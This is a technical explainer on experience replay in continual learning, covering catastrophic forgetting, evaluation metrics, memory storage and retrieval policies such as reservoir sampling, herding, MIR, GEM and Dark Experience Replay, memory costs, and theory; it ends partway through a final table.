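# Replaying stored examples in continual learning, its memory budgets and mixed batches, and the case against it

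## Why networks forget and why old examples are kept

Continual learning means training one model on data that arrives over time and whose distribution changes. A neural network that has learned one set of things and then trains only on another tends to lose the first, sometimes within a few training steps. Researchers call this sharp loss catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) describes replay, also called rehearsal or experience replay, as an old remedy and perhaps the most widely used. The trainer keeps some past examples, each an input with its label, and trains the model on them again alongside the new ones.

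### What goes wrong in training

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. An image classifier takes in a picture and puts out a score for every label it knows. A loss function measures how far those scores are from the correct answer. Training repeats one small step: draw a batch B of examples, compute the gradient of their average loss (the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the weights change), and move the weights a short way in the opposite direction. With θ for the weights and η for the length of the step,

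θ ← θ − η · ∇L(θ; B)

This works because the data is shuffled. If the trainer draws each batch at random from the whole dataset, the batch gradient equals, on average, the gradient of the loss over all the data. A single step may make the network worse on examples outside the batch, but later steps correct this when those examples are drawn again. Mitchell, Alliegro and colleagues (2025) point out in *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* that textbook methods assume a fixed distribution and a dataset that is complete before training starts.

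Suppose a network with four outputs, for the handwritten digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, trains on 0s and 1s until it is nearly perfect, and then on 2s and 3s only. Under the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the score of label c is p(c) − 1 if c is the correct label and p(c) if it is not, where p(c) is the probability the network gives to c. In the second phase 0 and 1 are never correct, so their gradients are always positive and every step pushes their scores down. The network soon labels almost any picture a 2 or a 3, even a clear 0.

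The damage goes deeper than the output scores, because the old and new digits share the earlier layers too. For a short step on new data, the loss on old data changes by roughly

−η · (∇L_old · ∇L_new)

The old loss falls if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, because the product in brackets is then positive, and rises if they point in opposing directions. A trainer who samples only new data never computes ∇L_old, and so can't use it to correct an update that would raise the old loss.

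Van de Ven and colleagues explain that the same network can learn both tasks if their examples are interleaved. Weights that solve both tasks therefore exist, but sequential training moves the network away from them, so a lack of capacity does not cause the forgetting.

### From addition sums to replay

Researchers expected some forgetting before they knew how severe it was. In 1986, Hinton and co-workers guessed that the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on older ones. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes a 1989 experiment in which McCloskey and Cohen trained a network until it had mastered the 17 sums that involve adding one, then trained it on the 17 that involve adding two. Within one to five passes of the new training, its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20%. Five passes later it was 1%,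 and by 15 passes it was zero. People given a comparable task, learning new partners for familiar nonsense syllables, forgot the old pairs gradually.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in networks that studied items one after another. He also found that further learning could make them worse at telling studied items from new ones. Both papers attribute the problem to the single set of shared weights, which also lets a network generalise.

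Some forgetting is less severe than test scores indicate. Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long a network took to relearn what it had apparently forgotten, and often found that it took very little time. French adds that later work also found forgetting that networks could not quickly reverse by relearning, so the problem remains.

McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed in 1995 that people avoid this kind of forgetting because the brain divides the work of learning. On their account, the hippocampus takes in new experiences quickly and then reinstates them repeatedly, so that the neocortex can absorb them slowly, interleaved with what it already knows. French also describes a suggestive result from rats that learned to press a lever for food after a fixed delay. Rats trained on a 40-second delay, then an 8-second one, then 40 seconds again learned the 40-second delay no faster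 the second time. Rats that had learned both delays together could later switch between them quickly. This is behavioural evidence about timing in one species, and French offers only as a reasonable interpretation that the first group's original learning was wiped out, but a standard network would produce nearly the same pattern.

Rehearsing old data is the engineering version of interleaving, and several groups tried it in the 1990s. Robins, whose 1995 paper is the usual reference, also tried a method that needed no stored data. He fed the network random patterns, recorded its outputs and trained it on those pairs. He called this pseudorehearsal, and it worked reasonably well on simple problems. The name "experience replay" came from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards and reuses its recorded experience to speed up training. In *On Tiny Episodic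 Memories in Continual Learning*, Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019) applied the name to labelled examples and acknowledged in a footnote that this use was much less established.

The obvious alternative to continual learning is joint training, which uses the data from every period at once. Companies do something similar when they periodically retrain a model from scratch, which is expensive. Replay is meant to get most of the benefit from a sample of the old data. A modest sample may be enough because, as van de Ven and colleagues note, learning something usually takes more work than retaining it. Other methods store no examples, and a common one penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. These methods often struggle to distinguish a class in an old task from a class in a new one. For example, a network will find it hard to learn what separates a 0 from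 a 2 if it never sees them together, and a few stored 0s let it compare the two.

### Three ways the data can change

In the digit example, the change consists of new classes. *CORe50*, a 2017 object recognition dataset, separates this from a second kind of change, in which known classes appear under new conditions, such as a different pose, lighting or background. It also has a test that combines the two.

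Old classes can change, which is what concept drift means in its narrower sense. Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment*, give the example of a classifier that first learns cats from kittens and dogs from adult dogs. Later it is shown adult cats and puppies. The labels are the same, but the old dividing line no longer separates the animals. In other cases the right label for the same input changes, as when a reader starts to want a newsletter that used to count as junk.

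*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) uses "concept drift" more broadly and separates two kinds by whether new data contradict earlier answers. In a virtual drift, inputs come from a new region, perhaps with new labels, but every earlier answer stays correct. A real drift changes the correct answer for inputs the model has already seen. The distinction matters for replay because a real drift can make stored examples wrong. An old photograph of a mug is still a correct example after the kitchen lighting changes, and a photograph of a kitten still shows a cat, though it may be little help with the cats now arriving. But the newsletter's junk label has become wrong, so replaying it trains the model on an error.

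Drift can be abrupt or gradual, and it can reverse. If earlier conditions return, examples that looked obsolete become useful again, so deleting all old examples at the first sign of change is risky.

### How researchers set the test

Most experiments use a much tidier stream than this. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the dominant method is to split an ordinary classification dataset into "tasks" that share no classes, then train the network on them one after another. Split MNIST, for example, divides the ten handwritten digits into five pairs. Experiments differ in what the network must answer at test time, and *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) sorts the possibilities by whether the network is told which task an input belongs to.

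Suppose the test picture is a 2. In task-incremental learning, the tester reveals that it comes from the second pair, so the network only has to choose between 2 and 3. The designer can even give each task its own network, which prevents forgetting entirely. In domain-incremental learning, the tester does not name the pair, but the question is the same for every pair, such as whether the digit is even or odd. In class-incremental learning, the network must choose among all the digits seen so far. An accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows the setting, because after two pairs a random guess is right half the time in the task-incremental test and a quarter of the time in the class-incremental one, and the gap widens with each new pair.

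Class-incremental tests add new classes over time, while domain-incremental tests present familiar classes in new settings. Ashrafee and colleagues criticize researchers for rarely combining the two, and for assuming in class-incremental work that old classes don't change. Stored examples in class-incremental tests therefore never go out of date. Good results for replay on these tests are evidence about forgetting as classes are added, but very little evidence about drift, where the old classes themselves change.

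Researchers also choose how often the network may see the data. Ordinary training makes many passes over a dataset, while in single-pass or online learning the network sees each new example once. This limit usually exempts stored examples, which favours replay. Chaudhry and colleagues, for example, allow one pass over the stream but train the network repeatedly on the examples in its memory.

### Average accuracy and forgetting

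Two numbers dominate the results. Write a(i, j) for the accuracy on test examples from task j after the network has finished training on task i, and T for the number of tasks. Chaudhry and colleagues give the standard definitions. Average accuracy is the mean over all tasks at the end of training:

A = [a(T, 1) + a(T, 2) + … + a(T, T)] / T

The forgetting of task j is the drop from its best earlier accuracy to its final one:

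f(j) = max over i < T of a(i, j) − a(T, j)

Average forgetting, F, is the mean of f(j) over every task except the last, which the network has had no chance to forget. Here are invented accuracies for a class-incremental test with three pairs of digits:

| After training on | Digits 0 and 1 | Digits 2 and 3 | Digits 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
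| 4 and 5 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

The last row gives A = (0.55 + 0.72 + 0.95) / 3 = 0.74. The first pair peaked at 0.98 and ended at 0.55, so f(1) = 0.43. The second fell from 0.96 to 0.72, so f(2) = 0.24. Average forgetting is (0.43 + 0.24) / 2, or about 0.34.

Another network might end on 0.90, 0.70 and 0.62, after peaks of 0.98 and 0.74 on the first two pairs. Its average accuracy is also 0.74, but its forgetting is only (0.08 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.06. It kept nearly everything it learned, but it learned the later digits poorly. At the extreme, a network that learns the first task and then never changes again has zero forgetting. Either measure can therefore mislead when read alone. It helps to also report the accuracy on each task straight after training on it, which averages 0.96 for the network in the table and 0.78 for the other.

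### Keeping up with the present

Another limitation of average accuracy is that it gives every past task the same weight, whether or not anyone will need that task again. It mainly measures retention (accuracy on data like that seen earlier) rather than adaptation (accuracy on data arriving now or soon).

Researchers usually measure adaptation by testing the model on each new example before training on it. The share of correct predictions so far is the online accuracy. Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* that this measure can mislead. On a stream of landmark photographs with 10,788 classes, a "classifier" that ignored the pictures and repeated the last label it had seen scored about 50%, because photographs of the same landmark tend to arrive together. They therefore proposed near-future accuracy, which tests the model on examples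 far enough ahead that such runs of labels have ended. To measure retention, they test the finished model on held-out examples from across the whole stream.

Retaining old knowledge and adapting to new data can conflict. Mitchell and colleagues imagine a robot that pushes boxes with hidden contents and must infer from each box's movement where its weight lies. Over time the typical load shifts. If the trainer keeps the robot's behaviour too close to what it was, the robot cannot improve on the loads that are now common, but if the trainer hardly constrains it, the robot forgets how to handle the rare ones. They argue that some forgetting is desirable here. Hammoud and colleagues doubt that adaptation requires poor retention, since remembering what the Eiffel Tower looks like should help with the next photograph of it in unfamiliar weather. Both views can be right for different data streams,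 because old knowledge helps as long as it still applies, and under real drift it no longer does.

Critics object to keeping old examples for three reasons. They say it is impractical, because storage costs money and the stream of data may never end. They also say it endangers the privacy of the people whose pictures, messages or records are stored. The third objection applies to retention-centred methods in general, including replay. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues, 2026) argues that such methods imitate training on a fixed dataset and so do not help a model adapt when the future stops resembling the past.

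## How the memory is filled and mixed into batches

Replay adds two operations to ordinary training. The trainer draws some old examples before each step and decides afterward whether to keep any of the new ones. In *Rehearsal revealed*, Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars (2021) call the rule for keeping examples the storage policy and the rule for drawing them the retrieval policy. Both operate within a fixed memory budget, which researchers usually count in slots of one example each.

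### One training step

Chaudhry and colleagues use the simplest version. The memory starts empty, and for every K new examples the trainer runs four lines:

```
1  B_new  ← the next K examples from the stream
2  B_old  ← K examples drawn at random from the memory
3  θ      ← θ − η · ∇L(θ; B_new and B_old together)
4  memory ← UpdateMemory(memory, B_new)
```

Line 1 is the same as in training without replay. If the stream is delivering 2s and 3s, B_new contains only those digits. Line 2 adds the 0s and 1s from memory. On the first step the memory is empty. Verwimp and colleagues use only new examples until the first task is over.

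Line 3 takes a single gradient step on the mixed batch of 2K examples. Because the loss is an average over the batch, its gradient is the average of the gradients on the new and old examples. Every update therefore includes an estimate of ∇L_old, computed from the K old examples. Line 4 comes last, so a new example cannot appear twice in the same batch. Both papers set K to 10.

Some implementations average the loss separately over the new and the stored examples and add the two averages, as in the loss given in *Rethinking Experience Replay* (Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues, 2020). When the two groups are the same size, this only doubles the length of the step compared with a single average over the whole batch. When they differ in size, it also changes their relative weight. If a batch has 10 new examples and 40 stored ones, a single average gives the stored examples 80% of the weight,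 while adding separate averages gives them half.

### Reservoir sampling

Line 4 needs a storage policy. A trainer who knew that 10,000 examples were coming could pick 100 positions in advance, but the length of a stream is usually unknown. Reservoir sampling keeps a fair random sample anyway. Vitter (1985), in *Random Sampling with a Reservoir*, credits the standard version to Alan Waterman. For a memory of m slots and a counter n that starts at zero, it runs as follows:

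```
for each new example (x, y):
    n ← n + 1
    if the memory holds fewer than m examples:
        put (x, y) in an empty slot
    else:
        j ← a whole number drawn at random from 1 to n
        if j ≤ m:
            overwrite slot j with (x, y)
```

After n examples, each of them is in the memory with probability m/n, no matter when it arrived. The proof is by induction. When n = m, every example so far has a slot, and m/m = 1. Now suppose the claim holds after n examples, and example n + 1 arrives. The random number j now runs from 1 to n + 1, and m of those values lead to storage, so the newcomer enters with probability m/(n + 1). An older example is in the memory beforehand with probability m/n. It loses its slot only if j equals that slot's number, which has probability 1/(n + 1), so it survives with probability n/(n + 1). Its chance of being in the memory afterwards is

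(m/n) · (n/(n + 1)) = m/(n + 1)

which is the same as the newcomer's.

With 100 slots, the 101st example is almost certain to enter the memory, while the 10,000th has a 1% chance. Vitter's formula for the number of examples that ever enter is m(1 + H_N − H_m), where m is the number of slots, N is the length of the stream and H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. For 100 slots and 10,000 examples, it gives about 560. The model trains on the other 9,440 or so only once, as they arrive, because they are never stored.

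The rule works without marked task boundaries, so it suits streams that change gradually. But it also copies the stream's proportions. *Imbalanced Continual Learning with Partitioning Reservoir Sampling* (2020) points out that if a few common classes dominate the stream, they also dominate the memory. *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning* (2019) raises the same objection about short tasks. A task that contributes 200 of 10,000 examples gets two of 100 memory slots on average, and has roughly a 13% chance of getting none.

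A small reservoir can lose classes even from a balanced stream. With C equally common classes, the chance that a particular class is absent from m slots is about

(1 − 1/C)^m

Buzzega and colleagues give this formula but describe it as the chance that at least one class is absent, which is higher than the formula's result. With ten classes and ten slots, each class has a 35% chance of being absent, so on average three or four of the ten are missing. With 50 slots, each class's chance of being absent is about 0.5%.

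At any given moment, this risk is the same for every class the stream has already delivered in full. It does more harm to early classes because the network may train without them for longer. Once the last stored 0 has lost its slot, no new 0s arrive to replace it, and the network trains without any for the rest of the stream. In experiments by Chaudhry and colleagues, the reservoir often dropped some of the earlier classes as tasks accumulated and the number of slots per class shrank, and forgetting increased.

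### Reserving space for each class

A ring buffer avoids the problem by dividing the memory in advance. Each of C classes gets m/C slots, and when those are full, each new example of the class overwrites the oldest. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) divides the memory by task instead and keeps the last examples from each.

This guarantee requires the trainer to know C beforehand. The space for future classes sits empty until they arrive, so after 10 of 100 classes, 90% of the memory is unused. Once a class stops arriving, its stored examples never change, and the network keeps training on the same few pictures of that class. Chaudhry and colleagues warn that this could lead to stronger overfitting (learning the particular pictures instead of the class) than with a reservoir, whose contents keep changing.

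A hybrid method, tested on a stream of 17 tasks with five classes each and a memory of 85 slots (one per class by the end), begins with a reservoir, which uses all the space from the start. When an earlier class has only one example left, the method switches to equal shares per class and makes room for new examples by overwriting those from over-represented classes.

The two rules also differ when a class keeps arriving while its appearance changes. A ring buffer keeps only the latest appearance, while a reservoir keeps a sample of every appearance so far. Standard class-incremental tests hardly show this difference because their classes don't change.

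*Balanced Reservoir Sampling*, from Buzzega and colleagues, changes only the final line of the reservoir rule. A new example enters with the same probability as before, but it overwrites a random member of whichever class currently has the most slots. They tested it on a toy stream of 1,020 items in six equal classes, with 12 slots, so the ideal was two per class. The mean squared distance from two was 0.28, against 1.64 for the plain reservoir. The plain reservoir's result is very close to chance, since one class's count in a random sample of 12 has a variance of about 12 · (1/6) · (5/6) = 1.67. Better balance means giving up the m/n guarantee for individual examples. A rare class that arrives late can still be left out, because its examples are no more likely to enter the memory than under the plain rule.

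Other variants give each example its own odds of being kept. *Information-theoretic Online Memory Selection for Continual Learning* (2022) gives pseudocode for a weighted reservoir, in which a score sets each example's chance of entering. If all scores are equal, this is an ordinary reservoir. Buzzega and colleagues also propose overwriting low-loss examples, reasoning that the network has already learned them. To avoid running the whole memory through the network, they store each example's loss beside it and update it whenever they replay the example.

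### Herding

The rules so far can all run on a stream, one example at a time, but herding needs all of a class's training data at once. *iCaRL* (Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2016) uses herding to choose a few pictures whose average resembles that of the whole class.

The comparison takes place in the network's feature space. A feature vector φ(x) is the list of numbers that the network computes from picture x just before its final classification layer. Let μ be the mean feature vector of the class. The trainer picks the examples p_1, p_2, … in order, and the kth pick is the picture x that minimises

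‖ μ − (1/k) · [φ(x) + φ(p_1) + … + φ(p_(k−1))] ‖

Each pick therefore brings the running average of the chosen set as close as possible to the class mean. Suppose a class has four pictures, each with a single feature, and the feature values are 1, 2, 4 and 9. Their mean is 4, so the first pick is 4. The second is 2, because 4 and 2 average 3, which is closer to the mean than adding 1 or 9 would give. The third is 9, because 4, 2 and 9 average 5, while 4, 2 and 1 average only 2.3. A rule that took the pictures nearest the mean would have chosen 1 third and left out the unusual picture, 9.

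The order of each class's list matters because its share of the memory shrinks as new classes arrive. With K slots and t classes seen so far, each class gets K/t slots. A memory of 2,000 slots holds 200 pictures per class when there are ten classes, and 20 when there are 100. By then the full data for the old classes is gone, so the trainer can't select again. Deleting from the end of each list is enough, because the pictures that remain were also chosen to approximate the class mean.

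Rebuffi and colleagues store pictures rather than feature vectors, because the network's features change as it learns and stored vectors would become outdated. At test time, iCaRL also uses the stored pictures for classification, averaging their current features within each class and assigning a new picture to the class with the nearest average.

Herding requires an extra run over the class's training data, and it is not clear that this improves results. *Revisiting Distillation and Incremental Classifier Learning* (2018) replaced herding with random selection in iCaRL, changed nothing else, and found that iCaRL worked as well on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

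### Which stored examples to replay

Most replay methods use uniform retrieval, where every stored example has the same chance of being drawn. This takes little compute and covers the whole memory over many steps. But replaying some of these examples helps little, because a training step on new data leaves the loss on many old examples unchanged or lowers it.

Aljundi, Caccia and colleagues (2019), in *Online Continual Learning with Maximally Interfered Retrieval*, look for the examples that the coming step would damage most. Their method, MIR, replaces line 2 of the loop with a rehearsal of the update:

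1. Compute the gradient on the new batch and take a trial step to θ′ = θ − η · ∇L(θ; B_new).
2. Draw a set of candidates at random from the memory.
3. Give each candidate (x, y) the score s(x) = ℓ(θ′; x, y) − ℓ(θ; x, y), the rise in its own loss ℓ.
4. Discard θ′, and take the real step from θ on the new batch together with the highest-scoring candidates.

In their handwritten-digit experiments, they drew 50 candidates at random and replayed the 10 with the highest scores. Starting from a random subset limits the computation and keeps the selection varied. When the new digits are 9s, the highest-scoring examples are likely to include 4s and 7s written in a similar way, which the network would otherwise begin to classify as 9s. A second version of the score compares the trial loss with the lowest loss recorded for that example, so it also detects examples whose loss has risen gradually over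 many steps.

MIR depends on the old labels still being right. In the newsletter example, training on the new label raises the loss on the stored copies marked "junk", so MIR gives them high scores and replays them even though their labels are now wrong. Uniform retrieval would replay them too, but only in proportion to their number. A storage policy that keeps high-loss examples has the same weakness as MIR.

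### Using the memory to constrain the update

A trainer can also use stored examples without training on them directly. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato expected direct training on a small memory to overfit, a worry that Chaudhry and colleagues later found overstated. Their alternative, Gradient Episodic Memory or GEM, uses the memory to check each update. Let g be the gradient on the new examples, and g_k the gradient on the stored examples of earlier task k. A negative g · g_k signals a conflict, so GEM looks for the gradient g̃ closest to g that conflicts with none of the old tasks:

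minimise ½ ‖g − g̃‖² subject to g̃ · g_k ≥ 0 for every earlier task k

If g already satisfies all the conditions, the trainer uses it unchanged. Otherwise the trainer solves a small optimisation problem, called a quadratic programme, with one variable per earlier task. Under the conditions, the old losses can fall but not rise, so new training can still improve old tasks. The conditions hold only approximately, because they assume a very short step and a memory that represents each task well.

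GEM needs a gradient for every earlier task at every step. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, replace all of these with one, g_ref, computed from a random batch of stored examples from all earlier tasks. If g · g_ref is zero or more, the trainer uses g. If it is negative, the trainer removes the conflicting part:

g̃ = g − [(g · g_ref) / (g_ref · g_ref)] · g_ref

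For example, if a network has two weights, with g = (3, −1) and g_ref = (0, 2), the dot product is −2, so the step would raise the old loss. The formula gives g̃ = (3, −1) + ½ · (0, 2) = (3, 0). Its dot product with g_ref is zero, so to a first approximation the old loss does not change.

Ordinary replay averages the two gradients instead, which gives (1.5, 0.5). The product of this with g_ref is 1, so the step lowers the old loss. The difference is just as clear when the gradients agree. A-GEM then ignores the memory, while replay goes on learning from it. Replay gives no guarantee for any single step, however. The product of its averaged gradient with g_ref is

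½ · (g · g_ref + ‖g_ref‖²)

which is negative when the conflict is strong and g_ref is short. That happens when the network already fits its stored examples closely. The old loss then rises a little, g_ref gets longer, and later steps pull harder in the other direction.

A-GEM's single condition protects only average performance on old tasks, so one old task can get worse if others improve enough. GEM protects each task separately, but can block a step that would have improved the average. Neither method distinguishes harmful changes from necessary ones, so if the memory is full of outdated newsletter labels, the constraint works against the correction the model needs.

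### Replaying the network's own scores

A label contains little information. It identifies a picture as a 2, but not as a 2 that looks rather like a 3. The network's raw scores for all the classes, called logits, contain this too. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, therefore store each input x with the list of logits z that the network produced when it first saw the example. Later the trainer penalises the network for moving away from those scores. With h_θ(x) for the current logits, the loss in Dark Experience Replay is

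L_new + α · E[ ‖z − h_θ(x)‖² ]

where E is the average over examples drawn from the memory and α sets the strength of the penalty. Storage is by reservoir, so the method needs no task boundaries. This is a form of distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce the outputs of another. Here the other networks are earlier states of the same one, caught at many different points in training.

Some of those states were poor. Just after an abrupt change in the stream, the network still leans heavily towards the old classes, and the logits stored at that moment record the bias. A version called DER++ also stores the true label y and adds an ordinary replay term:

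L_new + α · E[ ‖z − h_θ(x)‖² ] + β · E[ ℓ(θ; x, y) ]

The trainer makes a separate random draw from the memory for each of the two averages. Setting both α and β to 0.5 gave stable results. With α = 0 and β = 1, the formula becomes ordinary replay with the two groups averaged separately.

### How much weight the past receives

How strongly the past influences training depends on how the batches are mixed, not only on the size of the memory. Verwimp and colleagues write the expected gradient as a sum over examples, with each example's gradient multiplied by its probability of being drawn. A task's weight is the sum of the probabilities of its examples.

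Suppose there are ten tasks of equal size and half of every batch comes from memory. When the tenth task begins, it has weight 1/2 and each of the nine old tasks has 1/18, whereas in joint training each of the ten would have 1/10. The current task therefore counts nine times as much as any old one. The imbalance grows slightly during the task because a reservoir also takes in current examples. By the end of the task, all ten tasks have equal shares of the memory, so each old task has weight 1/20 and the current one has 11/20.

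Rebuffi and colleagues instead append the memory to the new dataset, shuffle the two together and make several passes over the result. With 500 stored and 5,000 new examples, the memory makes up 500/5,500, or about 9%, of the combined data, so a batch of 20 includes fewer than two old examples on average.

| Method | Current task | Each of nine old tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Half of each batch from memory, start of task ten | 50% | 5.6% |
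| Half of each batch from memory, end of task ten | 55% | 5.0% |
| 500 stored examples appended to 5,000 new ones | 91% | 1.0% |
| Joint training | 10% | 10% |

The 9% understates how much the old classes influence iCaRL's training, because the loss also has a distillation term. This term trains the network to reproduce its earlier scores for the old classes on every picture, including new ones.

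Appending stored examples to the new data also makes the memory's share of each batch depend on its size. Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting, Plasticity, and Co-observation*, split an image dataset into four equal chunks and pooled each new chunk with about 3%, 15% or 30% of every earlier one. By the fourth chunk, the smallest memory makes up about 8% of an average batch and the largest about 47%. The larger memory therefore has both more varied examples and more weight in training. If the memory always fills half of each batch, enlarging it adds only variety.

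To give all ten tasks equal weight at task ten, as joint training does, a trainer can either use 90 stored examples for every 10 new ones or multiply the loss on the stored group by nine. The first option makes each step take much more compute, and the second amplifies the noise from a small sample. Equal weights suit a model that will face all ten tasks equally often. If most future inputs will resemble the current task, it may be better to put half or more of the weight on current data.

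### One budget from start to finish

Suppose a stream has 10,000 examples split evenly across ten tasks, the memory has 100 slots, and each batch combines 10 new examples with 10 stored ones. Training takes 1,000 steps. The network trains on each new example once when it arrives, and on stored examples about 10,000 times in total, an average of about 100 per slot.

With a reservoir, about 560 examples pass through the slots, so several examples usually share each slot's 100 draws. Each example gets about 18 draws on average, but the number varies widely. One that enters early and stays until the end gets about 100.

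It is also possible to work out how often an example can expect to be replayed before anyone knows whether it will be stored. When the stream has reached position n, the example is in the memory with probability 100/n, and each stored example has a 1 in 10 chance of being in the next batch. Summing over the remaining steps, an example that arrived at position a can expect about

ln(10,000 / a)

replays. This comes to 2.3 for the 1,000th example, 0.7 for the 5,000th and almost none for the last. For the very first batch it is about 7.5. The memory is a fair sample at every moment, but over the whole run the older examples get more training, simply because they have been available for longer. The size of the memory drops out of the formula. Doubling the slots doubles an example's chance of being stored and halves its chance of being drawn once there, so the same 10,000 draws spread over more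 examples.

A ring buffer concentrates the draws much more. If each task is a single class with ten slots, the ten stored examples of the first class are fixed after 100 steps. They share the draws with ten others during the second class, with 20 during the third, and so on. By the end, each has been in a batch about 190 times.

When the trainer makes many passes over the new data, each stored example is replayed far more often. In *Rethinking Experience Replay*, Buzzega and colleagues estimate that an early example is replayed about 5,000 times in one set-up with 500 slots and 32 stored examples per batch. They therefore recommend storing the original pictures and applying a new random crop or flip each time one is drawn. Some earlier code stored the altered picture and replayed that same version every time.

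### From slots to bytes

A small image takes little space to store. A handwritten digit from MNIST has 28 × 28 grey pixels, which is 784 bytes at one byte per pixel. A CIFAR photograph has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 bytes. The 100-slot memory above would take about 78 kilobytes for digits and 307 kilobytes for photographs, plus a byte per label. At 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for larger networks, an uncompressed colour image takes about 150 kilobytes, so 2,000 take about 300 megabytes. Image compression would reduce this considerably.

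Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each represented by a number. At four bytes per number, a passage of 1,000 tokens takes 4 kilobytes, slightly more than a CIFAR photograph. A million such passages take 4 gigabytes.

When images are small, methods that store no examples do not necessarily save memory. Chaudhry and colleagues point out that methods that protect important weights need at least one extra number for every weight in the network. The network that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained on CIFAR-100 has 1,109,240 weights. At four bytes each, the extra numbers would take up 4.4 megabytes, enough to store more than 1,400 CIFAR photographs.

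Stored logits can take more memory than the inputs. For ten classes, they add 40 bytes to a 3,072-byte photograph, but for 1,000 classes they add 4,000 bytes and more than double the memory it needs. The problem is far worse with text, because a language model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary at every position. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the scores for a 1,000-token passage take 200 megabytes, while the passage itself takes 4 kilobytes.

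Aljundi and colleagues describe a version of their method that stores examples as compressed codes, so that more fit in the same space. Because the compressing network is trained beforehand and then kept fixed, the codes avoid the problem Rebuffi and colleagues saw in stored features, which go out of date as the network that produces them changes. However, the fixed network must also compress whatever arrives later in the stream, including kinds of picture it has never seen.

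## What theory says replay approximates

Joint training has an exact mathematical goal, and replay pursues it with most of the data missing. Let R_i(θ) be the expected loss, for a network with weights θ, on a fresh example from task i. After t tasks, joint training looks for the θ that minimises

J_t(θ) = R_1(θ) + R_2(θ) + … + R_t(θ)

A trainer who has only the current task's data can estimate R_t and nothing else. The other t − 1 terms drop out of the objective, so no part of it rises when the network gets worse at old tasks. Replay puts an estimate back in each gap. If M_i holds the stored examples from task i and D_t is the current dataset, the trainer minimises

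Ĵ_t(θ) = Avg(M_1) + … + Avg(M_(t−1)) + Avg(D_t)

where Avg(S) is the average loss over the examples in S. When the 2s and 3s arrive in the digit example, the missing term is the expected loss on 0s and 1s, and the average over a few dozen stored ones takes its place.

### Small samples and altered task weights

For a fixed θ, the average loss over s randomly stored examples is an unbiased estimate of R_i. Its typical error is about v/√s, where v is the standard deviation of the loss across examples, so going from 10 stored examples to 100 cuts the typical error by about two-thirds. But training adjusts θ to do well on those particular examples, and their average loss then understates the loss on the rest of the task.

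Verwimp and colleagues looked for this effect in image classifiers by mapping the loss around the trained weights. After a second task with replay, the network was still in the low-loss region it had reached after the first task, which helps explain why a tiny memory works at all. But it was near the edge of that region, where the loss was low for the stored examples and higher for test examples of the same task.

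The other error comes from the weight each task receives, and storing more examples doesn't fix it. J_t weights every task equally, while mixed batches usually give the current one more weight. Suppose a network has a single adjustable number θ, the old task's loss is θ² and the new task's is (θ − 1)². With equal weights, the best θ is 0.5. If the new task counts nine times as much, the best θ is 0.9. The weights would make no difference if the same θ were best for both tasks, so this error matters most when improving on one task means getting worse at another.

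Some methods set the balance explicitly. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) adds λ times a replay loss to the loss on the new task. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses the balance in an idealised generative model whose output is split between an old kind and a new kind. With the usual training loss and only new data, the best fit gives the old kind no share at all, even though the model could represent it perfectly. Replay prevents this only if it changes the mix of training data. If a tenth of that data is old, the best fit gives the old kind a tenth of the output. The calculation assumes unlimited data and one adjustable share. A real language model also receives a prompt, which often indicates the kind of output wanted, so the two kinds need not compete so directly.

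Even a trainer who stores every past example has only a sample of each task's possible data. Ding, Xu and Ji (2026), in *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning*, analyse full replay, in which each new task trains on the complete datasets of all tasks so far. In their model, each input combines a signal, which determines the label, with random noise. They prove that a network can learn a task almost perfectly and later fall to near-chance accuracy on it if the accumulated noise from later tasks outweighs the task's signal. Later tasks with a related signal can also help the network learn a task it at first failed to learn.

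The theorem covers a network with one hidden layer and an unusual cubic activation function, trained on datasets that are tiny compared with the input dimension. Such a network can easily memorise noise. The theorem therefore shows that replay can fail even when every example is stored, but not how often this happens in large networks with plenty of data.

### An objective in which nothing expires

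An example from the first task counts as much in J_t as a recent one, because the objective treats every past distribution as still valid. Verwimp and colleagues make this assumption explicit, with a constant test distribution equal to the union of all the tasks. This is the "fixed dataset" in the third criticism of replay.

Adaptation asks for something else, a low R_t(θ) on the current distribution. Let θ_J be the weights that minimise J_t. What they cost on current data is

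R_t(θ_J) − min over θ of R_t(θ)

This is zero if one θ is best for every task, and can be large if none is. The formula does not include the size of the memory. Joint training on the complete data incurs it as well, so a replay method that imitated joint training perfectly would too.

Averaging in old readings can increase error when the true mean drifts. For example, a sensor gives one reading per step, with variance 1, and its true mean rises by 0.1 per step, from 0.1 at step 1 to 10 at step 100. If a learner estimates the mean at step 100 by averaging all 100 readings, the estimate has an expected value of 5.05, which is 4.95 too low. Its expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, 4.95² + 1/100, or about 24.5. The average of the last five readings has an expected value of 9.8, so its expected squared error is 0.2² + 1/5 = 0.24.

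| Estimate of the mean at step 100 | Squared bias | Variance | Expected squared error |
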